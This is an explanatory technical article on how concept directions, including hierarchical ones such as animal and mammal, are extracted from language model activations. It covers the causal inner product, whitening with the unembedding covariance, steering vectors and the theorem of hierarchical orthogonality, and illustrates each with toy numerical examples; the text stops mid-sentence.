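# Extracting hierarchical concept directions from language model activations

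## Concepts, directions and the two vector spaces of a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many concepts, such as the French language, the past tense or animals, appear to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Concepts also form hierarchies. For example, every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. Researchers who extract concept directions want to know whether the directions reflect this hierarchy geometrically, and in particular whether the part that "dog" adds to "animal" is at a right angle to "animal". The answer depends on how angles are measured, which training a model to predict text does not determine.

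### From a text to the next word

A language model first splits a text such as "Long live the" into tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Each of these two components takes a linear projection of the current vector as its input and adds its output back to that vector. The vector is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original token vector and the outputs of all components so far. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation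 is the value of this vector at a given layer and token position.

After the last layer, only the activation at the last token matters for the next word. This is the context embedding, written λ(x) for a text x. A second table, the unembedding matrix, holds one fixed vector γ(y) for every token y in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the matching coordinates of λ(x) and γ(y) and adds up the products, which gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

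P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), or in short P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Suppose that the vectors had only two coordinates, with λ(x) = (2, 1), γ(king) = (1, 1) and γ(queen) = (1, −1). The logits are 3 for "king" and 1 for "queen". If the vocabulary held nothing else, "king" would get a probability of about 88% and "queen" about 12%.

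In this formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For "king" and "queen", that difference is λ(x)·(γ(king) − γ(queen)), here 2. Adding the same vector to every γ(y) would shift all of a context's logits by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged. Only differences between unembedding vectors affect the output, which is why so many definitions of a concept direction start from a difference between two words.

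Context embeddings λ(x) and unembedding vectors γ(y) belong to two different vector spaces, even though they have the same number of coordinates. The model combines them only through the product λ(x)·γ(y).

### The vector terms

An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The ordinary inner product, called the Euclidean inner product or dot product, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Their cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, as with (3,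 4) and (4, −3). Projection onto a direction keeps only the part of a vector that lies along it. The projection of (3, 4) onto the direction of (1, 0) is (3, 0), and the remainder, (0, 4), is orthogonal to that direction.

The covariance of two coordinates across a collection of vectors is the average product of their deviations from their means. In the collection (1, 1), (−1, −1), the coordinates rise and fall together, and their covariance is 1. Adding (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the collection lowers it to 0. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal.

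The dot product is one of many inner products. Another might give the first coordinate four times the weight of the second. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal under the dot product, but their weighted inner product is 4 − 1 = 3.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three interpretations of it. In the first, a concept is a difference between word vectors. For example, "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", and their shared direction is the concept of gender. In the second, a concept is something that a linear probe can measure. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that predicts, for example,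 whether the text is in French. In the third, a concept is a steering vector, which can be added to an activation to change that concept in the output without changing other concepts.

The first two readings coincide at the output layer. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the softmax formula gives log-odds of λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) for "queen". If that difference is a positive multiple of a common gender direction, the log-odds are the same multiple of the dot product of λ(x) with the gender direction, so this direction serves as a linear probe. The same direction applies to king/queen and the French pair roi/reine, though the multiple may differ. A probe fitted to data can still mix language into gender, which the word difference would not do. This could happen if, for example, the French texts in the data were mostly about men.

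Steering adds a vector v to the context embedding, which shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), the same amount in every context. For v to change gender but leave language unchanged, this product must be positive for gender pairs and zero for translation pairs. The v that meets both conditions generally differs from the gender direction. Park and colleagues convert one into the other with their "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are orthogonal.

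They tested all three readings on Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each of 27 concepts, they collected pairs of words that differ only in that concept, estimated a direction from all the pairs but one, and projected the remaining pair onto it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction far better than random word pairs did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction estimated only from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. After "Long live the", adding a gender steering vector at strength 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word and left "king" in fifth place; at 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five. These results are good, but they cover only the output layer of one model and concepts that have ready-made word pairs.

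The history begins with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a small recurrent network on 320 million words of broadcast news and found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". The same arithmetic gave the correct answer to almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, where guessing gets a small fraction of a percent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on earlier analogy tests but under 30% on a larger one. They credit a 2022 paper on toy neural networks by Elhage and colleagues with making the linear representation hypothesis popular under its present name. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white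 stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, so whether the representation appeared linear depended on how the researchers described the concept. The formal work on word pairs dates from the same year, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it to hierarchies. The survey counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

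A strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for each claim, and to state whether the feature can merely be decoded from an activation or whether the model uses it to produce its output. They also point out that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

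### Parent and child concepts

The word-pair method suits gender and language because each word has an obvious counterpart. It doesn't suit "animal", because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park and colleagues' 2024 paper instead assigns each concept w a set of tokens, 𝒴(w), that have the attribute. The set for mammal includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another when its set is contained in the other's. For example, mammal is a child of animal because 𝒴(mammal) ⊆ 𝒴(animal). The definition depends only on set inclusion, not on similarity, typical members or contexts.

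Nested concepts, such as animal and mammal, also differ from gender and language because they cannot vary freely. All four combinations of male or female with English or French exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"), but there are no mammals that are not animals. A rule that makes freely varying concepts orthogonal therefore does not directly apply to nested concepts, and any claim about the angle between animal and mammal needs a separate argument.

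The sets come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into synsets (sets of synonyms that share one sense) and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific. The synset mammal.n.01, the first noun sense of "mammal", is a descendant of animal.n.01. Park and colleagues gave each synset all the words in it or its descendants, so "dog" belongs to both synsets. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only synsets with at least 50 words in the 256,000-token vocabulary of Google's Gemma model. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. Most experiments on hierarchical directions use WordNet in a similar way and are subject to its limits. WordNet separates the senses of a word, but the unembedding matrix holds one vector per token, so the sets for birds and machines both include the same vector for "crane".

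### Orthogonal by which inner product?

In the toy model, γ(king) = (1, 1) and γ(queen) = (1, −1) are orthogonal under the dot product. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every context embedding. The word vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the context embedding (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). The logits are still 3 and 1, so the probabilities don't change, but the cosine between the two word vectors rises from 0 to 0.6. Park and colleagues show that any invertible linear transformation of the unembedding vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged if the context embeddings undergo the matching inverse transformation. Because training adjusts the model only through its probabilities, it doesn't favor any of these versions over the others, and there is no obvious reason to expect dot products between concept directions to be meaningful.

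*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the usual measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear change preserves whether a vector lies in the span of some others. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and orthogonality, and of these, uniform rescaling does not preserve lengths. Probes and steering vectors change in opposite ways. Doubling a coordinate of the activations doubles the steering vector's entry, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen an inner product, even though both are arrays of the same length.

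The choice of inner product cannot change what an undisturbed model outputs, but it determines which vector a researcher adds to an activation or removes from it, and that can change the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside hierarchies. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve forms a loop. Distances along it correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For questions about people's ages, where the curve is open, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. When they moved an activation from one day to another along the curve, probability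 passed through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Weekdays and ages are ordered rather than nested, and a curved path departs further from the dot product than a different inner product does. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of geometry can change behaviour, but not whether it does so for nested concepts such as animal and dog. When a researcher reports that two concept directions are orthogonal, which inner product are they using, and does the model's behaviour depend on it?

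## The causal inner product and how it is estimated

Training does not determine an inner product, so Park and colleagues proposed one based on the meanings of concepts in 2023. Under this causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Their paper proves that it converts a word-pair direction into a steering vector and shows how to estimate it from the unembedding vectors alone. Both results depend on assumptions about how many independent concepts a model represents and how evenly its vocabulary covers them.

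### Why training leaves angles open

Doubling one coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving it in every context embedding is one case of a general rule. Let A be any invertible matrix, that is, a linear change of coordinates that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) and every context embedding λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Every logit stays the same:

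(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

Training therefore does not distinguish between the two versions, even though the angles between their unembedding directions can differ almost arbitrarily. For any two unembedding directions that are not parallel, one choice of A makes them orthogonal and another brings them within a degree of each other. Training on more text would not narrow this range.

Products between a context embedding and an unembedding vector stay the same under every change of this kind, and they are enough for reading a concept out of a vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal. Linear probes still recover both features perfectly if the probe for each feature is orthogonal to the vector for the other. But to compare two concept directions within the same space, a researcher has to add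 a principle from outside the training objective.

### Causally separable concepts

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. A binary concept such as gender has two values, and changing only that concept's value turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a possible output. Gender and English/French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word's language cannot be both French and Russian. Verb tense and noun plurality are not separable either, because they apply to different kinds of word. The definition does not depend on frequencies, so gender and language would remain separable even if nearly all French text were about men.

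A causal inner product is an inner product that equals zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts. "Causal" refers to this model of how outputs arise, not to a cause established by experiment. The definition does not set the angle between the directions of concepts that are not separable, including nested ones such as animal and mammal.

Consider a vocabulary of four words with these unembedding vectors:

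γ(king) = (−2.83, −1.41), γ(queen) = (0, −1.41), γ(roi) = (0, 1.41), γ(reine) = (2.83, 1.41).

Going from "king" to "queen", or from "roi" to "reine", adds (2.83, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). Going from "king" to "roi", or from "queen" to "reine", adds (2.83, 2.83), so the language direction is (1, 1). Gender and language are causally separable, but the Euclidean cosine between their directions is 0.71 (an angle of 45 degrees), so the dot product is not a causal inner product for this vocabulary.

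### From word pairs to steering vectors

Park and colleagues define the steering direction through pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The second text makes female words more likely than the first does, without changing the distribution of any causally separable concept. If the context embeddings of all such pairs differ in the same direction, that direction is the steering direction λ_W of the concept W. Clean text pairs are hard to find but word pairs are easy to collect, so it would be useful to compute λ_W from the word-pair direction γ_W.

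The condition on a gender steering vector, a positive product with gender pairs and zero with translation pairs, generalises to every concept Z that is causally separable from W:

λ_W·γ_Z = 0 and λ_W·γ_W > 0.

In the four-word vocabulary, a gender steering vector (a, b) must satisfy a + b = 0 and a > 0, so it points along (1, −1). Adding the gender direction (1, 0) instead would raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king" by the same amount.

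With d coordinates instead of two, each separable concept still gives one equation. Suppose W has d − 1 separable partners whose directions form a basis together with γ_W, so none of the d directions is a linear combination of the others. The solutions to the equations then form a line, and the inequality selects one half of it, so the steering direction is unique.

Any inner product of two vectors a and b has the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive inner product with itself. If the inner product is causal, the vector Mγ_W meets both conditions. Its dot product with γ_Z is the causal inner product of γ_W and γ_Z, which is zero, and its dot product with γ_W is the causal inner product of γ_W with itself, which is positive. Only one direction meets these conditions, so λ_W = Mγ_W up to a positive factor. Changing coordinates with A = M^(1/2),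 the matrix whose square is M, makes the word-pair direction and the steering direction identical, because A⁻ᵀMγ_W = M^(1/2)γ_W = Aγ_W.

The basis assumption is strong. LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 coordinates, so each concept would need 4,095 separable partners with linearly independent directions. The experiments covered only 27 concepts, and several of these, such as the verb endings, are not separable from one another. With too few partners, Mγ_W still satisfies every equation, but so do other vectors, which may change the output in ways that no listed concept covers. Having too many partners is also a problem, because a 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more mutually separable concepts than that, no inner product can make them all orthogonal. We should therefore expect λ_W = Mγ_W to hold only approximately in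 a real model.

### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues use the vocabulary to estimate a matrix M that makes every causally separable pair of concepts orthogonal. They judged it infeasible to solve for M from measured concept directions, because this would take thousands of concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. If we draw a token uniformly at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Based on this intuition, they assume that for causally separable W and Z, the numbers λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are statistically independent when γ is the vector of a randomly drawn token. The proof needs only the weaker condition that these two numbers are uncorrelated.

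From here on, Σ stands for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Take d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, scale each direction so that its causal inner product with itself is 1, and let the directions be the columns of a matrix G. The estimate follows in four steps:

1. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1 under M, so GᵀMG = I, where I is the identity matrix. Hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
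2. The steering directions are the columns of MG. Their products with a random token's vector are uncorrelated, so (MG)ᵀΣ(MG) is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
3. Solving for Σ gives Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. Setting D = I gives Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and therefore M = Σ⁻¹.

The estimated causal inner product of two unembedding vectors a and b is aᵀΣ⁻¹b. An equivalent recipe is to transform the whole vocabulary once,

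g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y) − μ),

where μ is the mean unembedding vector, and to use ordinary dot products afterwards. The transformed vectors have the covariance Σ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2) = I, so this is a whitening. Subtracting μ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and makes no difference to word pairs, where it cancels out. It starts to matter in the 2024 extension by Park and colleagues to concepts such as "animal".

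For the four-word vocabulary, μ is (0, 0) and, with each inner bracket giving one row,

Σ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]].

Multiplying gender (1, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.5, −0.5), the steering direction the equations produced. The causal inner product of gender and language (1, 1) is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Whitening moves "king" to (−1.34, −0.45), "queen" to (0.45, −1.34), "roi" to (−0.45, 1.34) and "reine" to (1.34, 0.45), so the four words form a square instead of a slanted parallelogram.

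Conversely, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal under the dot product but not under the causal inner product. Their causal inner product is −0.5 and their causal lengths are 0.71 and 1, so their causal cosine is −0.71. The direction (0, 1) leads from "queen" to "roi", from English to French and from female to male, so a negative cosine with the male-to-female direction (1, 0) makes sense. The dot product does not show that the two directions are partly opposed.

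The estimate is correct because the vocabulary contains every combination of gender and language. Without "reine", every French word would be male, and the same calculation would give gender and language a causal cosine of 0.5. Real vocabularies have many such gaps. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no vector of its own. The French words "bas" and "est" have vectors, but the same vectors also represent fragments of "basalt" and "estuary". Fragments and rare tokens count as much as common words in a uniform draw, so Σ partly reflects how the tokenizer splits words.

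Park and colleagues checked the assumption on LLaMA-2's whole vocabulary. The products for gender and English/French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb endings (as in "adds" and "adding") were correlated. But if λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W and λ_Z = Σ⁻¹γ_Z, the covariance of the two products is γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, which is the estimated causal inner product. The check therefore gives the assumption no independent support, because it repeats their finding that separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under the estimate.

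### Σ⁻¹ for words, Σ for contexts

The matrix Σ⁻¹ applies only to unembedding vectors. If these are transformed by Σ^(−1/2), context embeddings must be transformed by Σ^(1/2) to keep the logits the same, and the causal inner product of two context vectors u and v becomes uᵀΣv. Adding v to a context embedding changes the logit of each token y by v·γ(y), and vᵀΣv is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary. A steering vector therefore has a large causal length if it changes some tokens' logits much more than others.

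Σ and Σ⁻¹ are easy to confuse. In the example, Σ⁻¹ converts the gender and language directions into the steering directions (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). The inner product of these steering directions under Σ is 0, as it should be. Using Σ⁻¹ instead would give a cosine of −0.95 and make gender and language look almost opposite.

| Kind of vector | Whitened form | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vectors, differences between words, probe weights | Σ^(−1/2)a | aᵀΣ⁻¹b |
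| Context embeddings, differences between contexts, steering vectors | Σ^(1/2)u | uᵀΣv |

Probe weights belong in the unembedding space because they are multiplied with an activation, just as an unembedding vector is. A difference in means between two sets of context embeddings is already in the context embedding space, so a researcher can add it to a context embedding without converting it.

### The inner products that the definition leaves open

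Park and colleagues chose to set D = I and admit they have no principle for this choice. Making d concepts orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, but a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The remaining d numbers (4,096 for LLaMA-2) form the diagonal of D, and each sets the length of one concept's direction relative to the others. With D = I, a difference between two words counts as long along a concept if it is large compared with the spread of the whole vocabulary along that concept.

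Separable concepts stay orthogonal for any D, and the steering directions stay the same because the conditions make them unique. Other angles depend on D. In the four-word vocabulary, the cosine between gender and the queen-to-roi direction is −0.71 only because D = I gives the gender and language directions equal lengths. If the squared length of the gender direction were nine times that of the language direction, the cosine would be −0.95, and with the ratio reversed it would be −0.32. Nested concepts are not separable, so an angle measured between them may reflect the choice of D as well as the model, unless a further argument shows that the two directions being compared belong to separable concepts.

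The definition still excludes most inner products. Under the assumptions above, the dot product is a causal inner product only if the concept directions coincide with the principal axes of the vocabulary, the orthogonal directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. If the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the dot product and the estimated causal inner product give the same cosines. LLaMA-2 is close enough to this case that most separable concepts are also roughly orthogonal under the dot product, but Gemma-2B is not. Park and colleagues suspect that initialisation or the training procedure is responsible.

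*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers another explanation. The product of a concept's steering vector with its own word-pair direction must be large, while products between unrelated concepts must often be small. If each concept's two vectors also point roughly the same way, the word-pair directions of unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal. These conditions can fail in real models.

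The choice of inner product can affect whether sparse autoencoders find coherent features. These networks reconstruct each vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports coherent features in the whitened unembedding matrix but none in the raw one, although this judgement rests on reading examples of the words that activate each feature.

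Separability implies orthogonality under a causal inner product, but the reverse does not hold because, as Lee and colleagues note, random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats near-zero causal inner products between language concepts as a sign of approximate separability. That inference needs evidence beyond the geometry, such as a list of the words that realise each combination of concepts.

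### Concepts without word pairs

Many concepts that people want to detect or steer have no single-token pairs. For example, the falsehood of "The earth is flat" belongs to the whole sentence rather than to any one word. Even where pairs exist, they can be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender.

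They drop both word pairs and separability, and define a concept as a unit vector in an idealised space, into which a matrix Ψ maps the model's activations. To find the vector for truthfulness, they take pairs of prompts, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, and subtract the activations. They map each difference δ into the idealised space and scale it to length 1. They assume that the results scatter around the true concept vector according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the concept vector that makes the observed differences most probable. Back in the activation space, it has the direction of

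δ₁/‖Ψδ₁‖ + δ₂/‖Ψδ₂‖ + … + δₖ/‖Ψδₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Nguyen and Leng tried two choices of Ψ. The identity matrix gives the ordinary length of each difference, and Σ^(1/2) gives its causal length √(δᵀΣδ), with Σ rather than Σ⁻¹ because activations are on the context side.

In LLaMA-2 models, both choices gave nearly the same directions for truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant), and both were close to the plain difference in means. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to Σ stretching different directions by similar amounts in these models. The formula suggests a second reason, which is that Ψ only affects each example's weight in the sum, whereas the 2023 method multiplies the direction itself by Σ⁻¹. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the choice of inner product doesn't matter elsewhere.

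The method works for concepts that can't be expressed as word pairs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, it picked the right answer 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% of the time in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This was 1.3 to 2 percentage points better than the same procedure with principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation among the differences. But without separability, the framework doesn't determine which concepts should be orthogonal. Applying Σ to activations from middle layers also goes beyond the original theory, which covers only the last layer.

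### An inner product that changes with the context

Three years after the original paper, some of the same researchers moved away from a single fixed inner product. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observe that constant log-odds do not guarantee constant probabilities. Suppose that after "He is my" the logits are 2 for "father", 2 for "friend" and −2 for "mother", which gives "father" and "friend" a probability of about 50% each. A steering vector lowers the logit of "father" and raises that of "mother" in equal steps, without changing the logit of "friend". Halfway through, "father" and "mother" both have a logit of 0, and the probability of "friend" has risen to 79%. Once the logits of "father" and "mother" have swapped, the probability of "friend" is back to about 50%.

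Their alternative measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For small steps, this amounts to replacing Σ by Cov(γ | λ), the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. Given a linear probe β for the target concept, each small step Δλ solves

Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εβ,

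where ε is a small positive number. If all tokens were equally likely, Cov(γ | λ) would be Σ and the step would be εΣ⁻¹β, which has the same form as the 2023 conversion from word-pair direction to steering direction. In this sense, the fixed causal inner product describes a model with no preference among next words. In real contexts, a few tokens often hold most of the probability, and the covariance then misses whole directions. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, it contains no variation from "father" to "mother", and the equation has no solution. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance so that they can still solve it.

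They prove that the resulting path, called dual steering, reaches a given probe reading with the smallest possible divergence from the original distribution. In Gemma 3 4B, dual steering moved less probability to unrelated tokens than adding the probe vector to the context embedding did. That baseline uses no covariance, so the comparison does not show how much a changing covariance improves on the fixed Σ.

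*The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, covers the causal inner product, its extension to hierarchies, and dual steering. The claims about hierarchies use the fixed inner product. If the covariance changed from one text to the next, the angle between "animal" and what "mammal" adds to it could also change, and there would be no single angle to test.

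## Parent and child concepts as vectors

The causal inner product does not determine the angle between "animal" and "mammal", because the two concepts cannot vary independently. Park and colleagues (2024) therefore also require a vector for "animal" to make animals more likely without changing which animal comes next. From this they derive a length for each concept vector and a right angle between a parent's vector and the innovation, which is the part that a child adds to its parent. They then look for both properties in two language models.

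All vectors in this section are in whitened coordinates, and g(y) is the whitened vector of token y. In these coordinates, the dot product of two vectors is their causal inner product. A concept's probe and steering vector also point in the same direction, so a single vector ℓ_w can serve as both for a concept w.

### Why a direction is not enough

A direction is enough to represent gender, because the vector's length only determines how strongly it steers the model. Park and colleagues call a concept with two opposing values, such as male and female, a binary contrast and write it male ⇒ female. They call "is an animal", which has no word pairs to define it, a binary feature.

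Hierarchies also require subtracting concept vectors, and the result depends on their lengths, which directions alone don't specify. The innovation of "dog" is ℓ_dog − ℓ_animal. If ℓ_dog = (2, 1) and ℓ_animal = (2, 0), the innovation is (0, 1), at a right angle to "animal". If ℓ_animal is instead (4, 0), which has the same direction, the innovation is (−2, 1), at 153 degrees to "animal". Both versions of ℓ_animal steer the output towards animals, so the angle of the innovation is meaningless until a rule fixes the lengths.

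### Raising "animal" without choosing an animal

The 2023 definition of a steering vector protects only causally separable concepts, which is too weak for "animal". The contrast mammal ⇒ bird is not separable from "animal", so the definition would accept a vector that favours mammals over birds. The 2024 definition covers this case. For every context embedding ℓ and every α > 0, a vector ℓ_W for the concept W must satisfy

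P(W = 1 | ℓ + αℓ_W) > P(W = 1 | ℓ) and P(Z | ℓ + αℓ_W) = P(Z | ℓ),

where Z is any concept that is either causally separable from W or subordinate to it. A contrast is subordinate to "is an animal" if both of its values are animals, as in dog ⇒ cat, or if neither is, as in car ⇒ flower. For such a contrast, the second condition means that the odds between the two values stay the same.

Suppose the logits after "I have a" are 3 for "dog" and 2 for both "parrot" and "car", so "dog" is 2.7 times as likely as either. A vector that adds 1 to just the logits of "dog" and "parrot" raises the odds of "dog" over "car" to 7.4 and leaves the odds of "dog" over "parrot" at 2.7. A vector that adds 1.5 to "dog" and 0.5 to "parrot" also favours animals, but it raises the odds of "dog" over "parrot" to 7.4. The new definition excludes this second vector because it mixes "animal" with "mammal".

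The requirement applies only to the parent's vector. The vector for "animal" must not change the relative odds of different kinds of animal, but the vector for "dog" may make animals more likely, and almost has to, since dogs are animals.

### How the readout sets the length

The new condition determines a length because it applies to single tokens as well as to whole categories. Adding ℓ_W to a context embedding changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by ℓ_W·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For "animal", this has three consequences:

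1. If both tokens are animals, the contrast between them is subordinate to "animal", so the change must be zero. All animal tokens therefore have the same dot product with ℓ_W.
2. If neither token is an animal, the same argument applies, so all other tokens also share one value.
3. If y₁ is an animal and y₀ is not, the log-odds must rise, so the value for animals is the higher of the two.

Let u_w be the vector of length 1 in this direction, and let b_w be the gap between the two values along it. The origin of the token vectors is free, so we can shift it until the lower value is zero:

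u_w·g(y) = b_w if y is in 𝒴(w), and 0 otherwise,

where 𝒴(w) is the set of tokens that have the attribute w. Park and colleagues give the concept vector the length b_w, so ℓ_w = b_w u_w. The readout ℓ_w·g(y) is then b_w², the squared length of the concept vector, for every member of the concept, and 0 for every other token. This rule leaves no room for degrees of membership. "Dog", "oyster" and "animal" itself must all have the same readout on "animal".

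All concepts must share one origin, and it has to set the readout for each concept's non-members to zero. Each concept contributes one linear equation for the origin. In a space with d dimensions, d concepts with linearly independent vectors determine the origin, and the theorem does not guarantee that it works for any other concept. In their experiments, Park and colleagues use the mean of the vocabulary as the origin, which is a close approximation for concepts that cover few tokens. If 1% of tokens are animals and the gap between animals and other tokens is scaled to 1, exact readouts would be 0.99 for animals and −0.01 for everything else, rather than 1 and 0.

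### From readouts to right angles

Take a parent w and a child z, such as animal and mammal. Subtracting the parent's readout from the child's shows what happens to each token's logit when we add the innovation ℓ_z − ℓ_w to a context embedding:

| Tokens | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Mammals | ‖ℓ_z‖² − ‖ℓ_w‖² |
| Other animals | −‖ℓ_w‖² |
| All other tokens | 0 |

The odds within each group stay the same, while the odds of mammals over other animals rise. Park and colleagues conclude that the innovation represents the contrast "other animal ⇒ mammal". Both values of this contrast are animals, so it is subordinate to "animal", and adding ℓ_w must not change it. They then use the causal inner product, under which a vector that leaves a concept unchanged is orthogonal to that concept's vector, so ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

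The full theorem of hierarchical orthogonality has four parts, where ⊥ means "is orthogonal to":

- (a) A parent is orthogonal to its child's innovation: ℓ_w ⊥ ℓ_z − ℓ_w. For example, "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal".
- (b) A parent is orthogonal to the contrast between two of its children: ℓ_w ⊥ ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀. For example, "animal" is orthogonal to mammal ⇒ bird.
- (c) A contrast between two concepts is orthogonal to a contrast between two children of one of them: ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ ⊥ ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀. For example, plant ⇒ animal is orthogonal to mammal ⇒ bird.
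- (d) Successive innovations are orthogonal: ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ ⊥ ℓ_w₂ − ℓ_w₁, where w₂ is a child of w₁ and w₁ a child of w₀. For example, what "animal" adds to "organism" is orthogonal to what "mammal" adds to "animal".

Part (b) follows from applying (a) to both children and subtracting the results. For (c), the "animal" vector is orthogonal to the mammal ⇒ bird vector by (b). The "plant" vector is orthogonal to it too, because mammals and birds are both non-plants, which makes the mammal ⇒ bird contrast subordinate to "is a plant". The difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors is therefore also orthogonal to the mammal ⇒ bird vector.

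Part (d) uses Pythagoras. By (a), the squared length of the difference between a concept and any of its ancestors equals the difference between their squared lengths. The squared lengths of the two successive innovations therefore add up to

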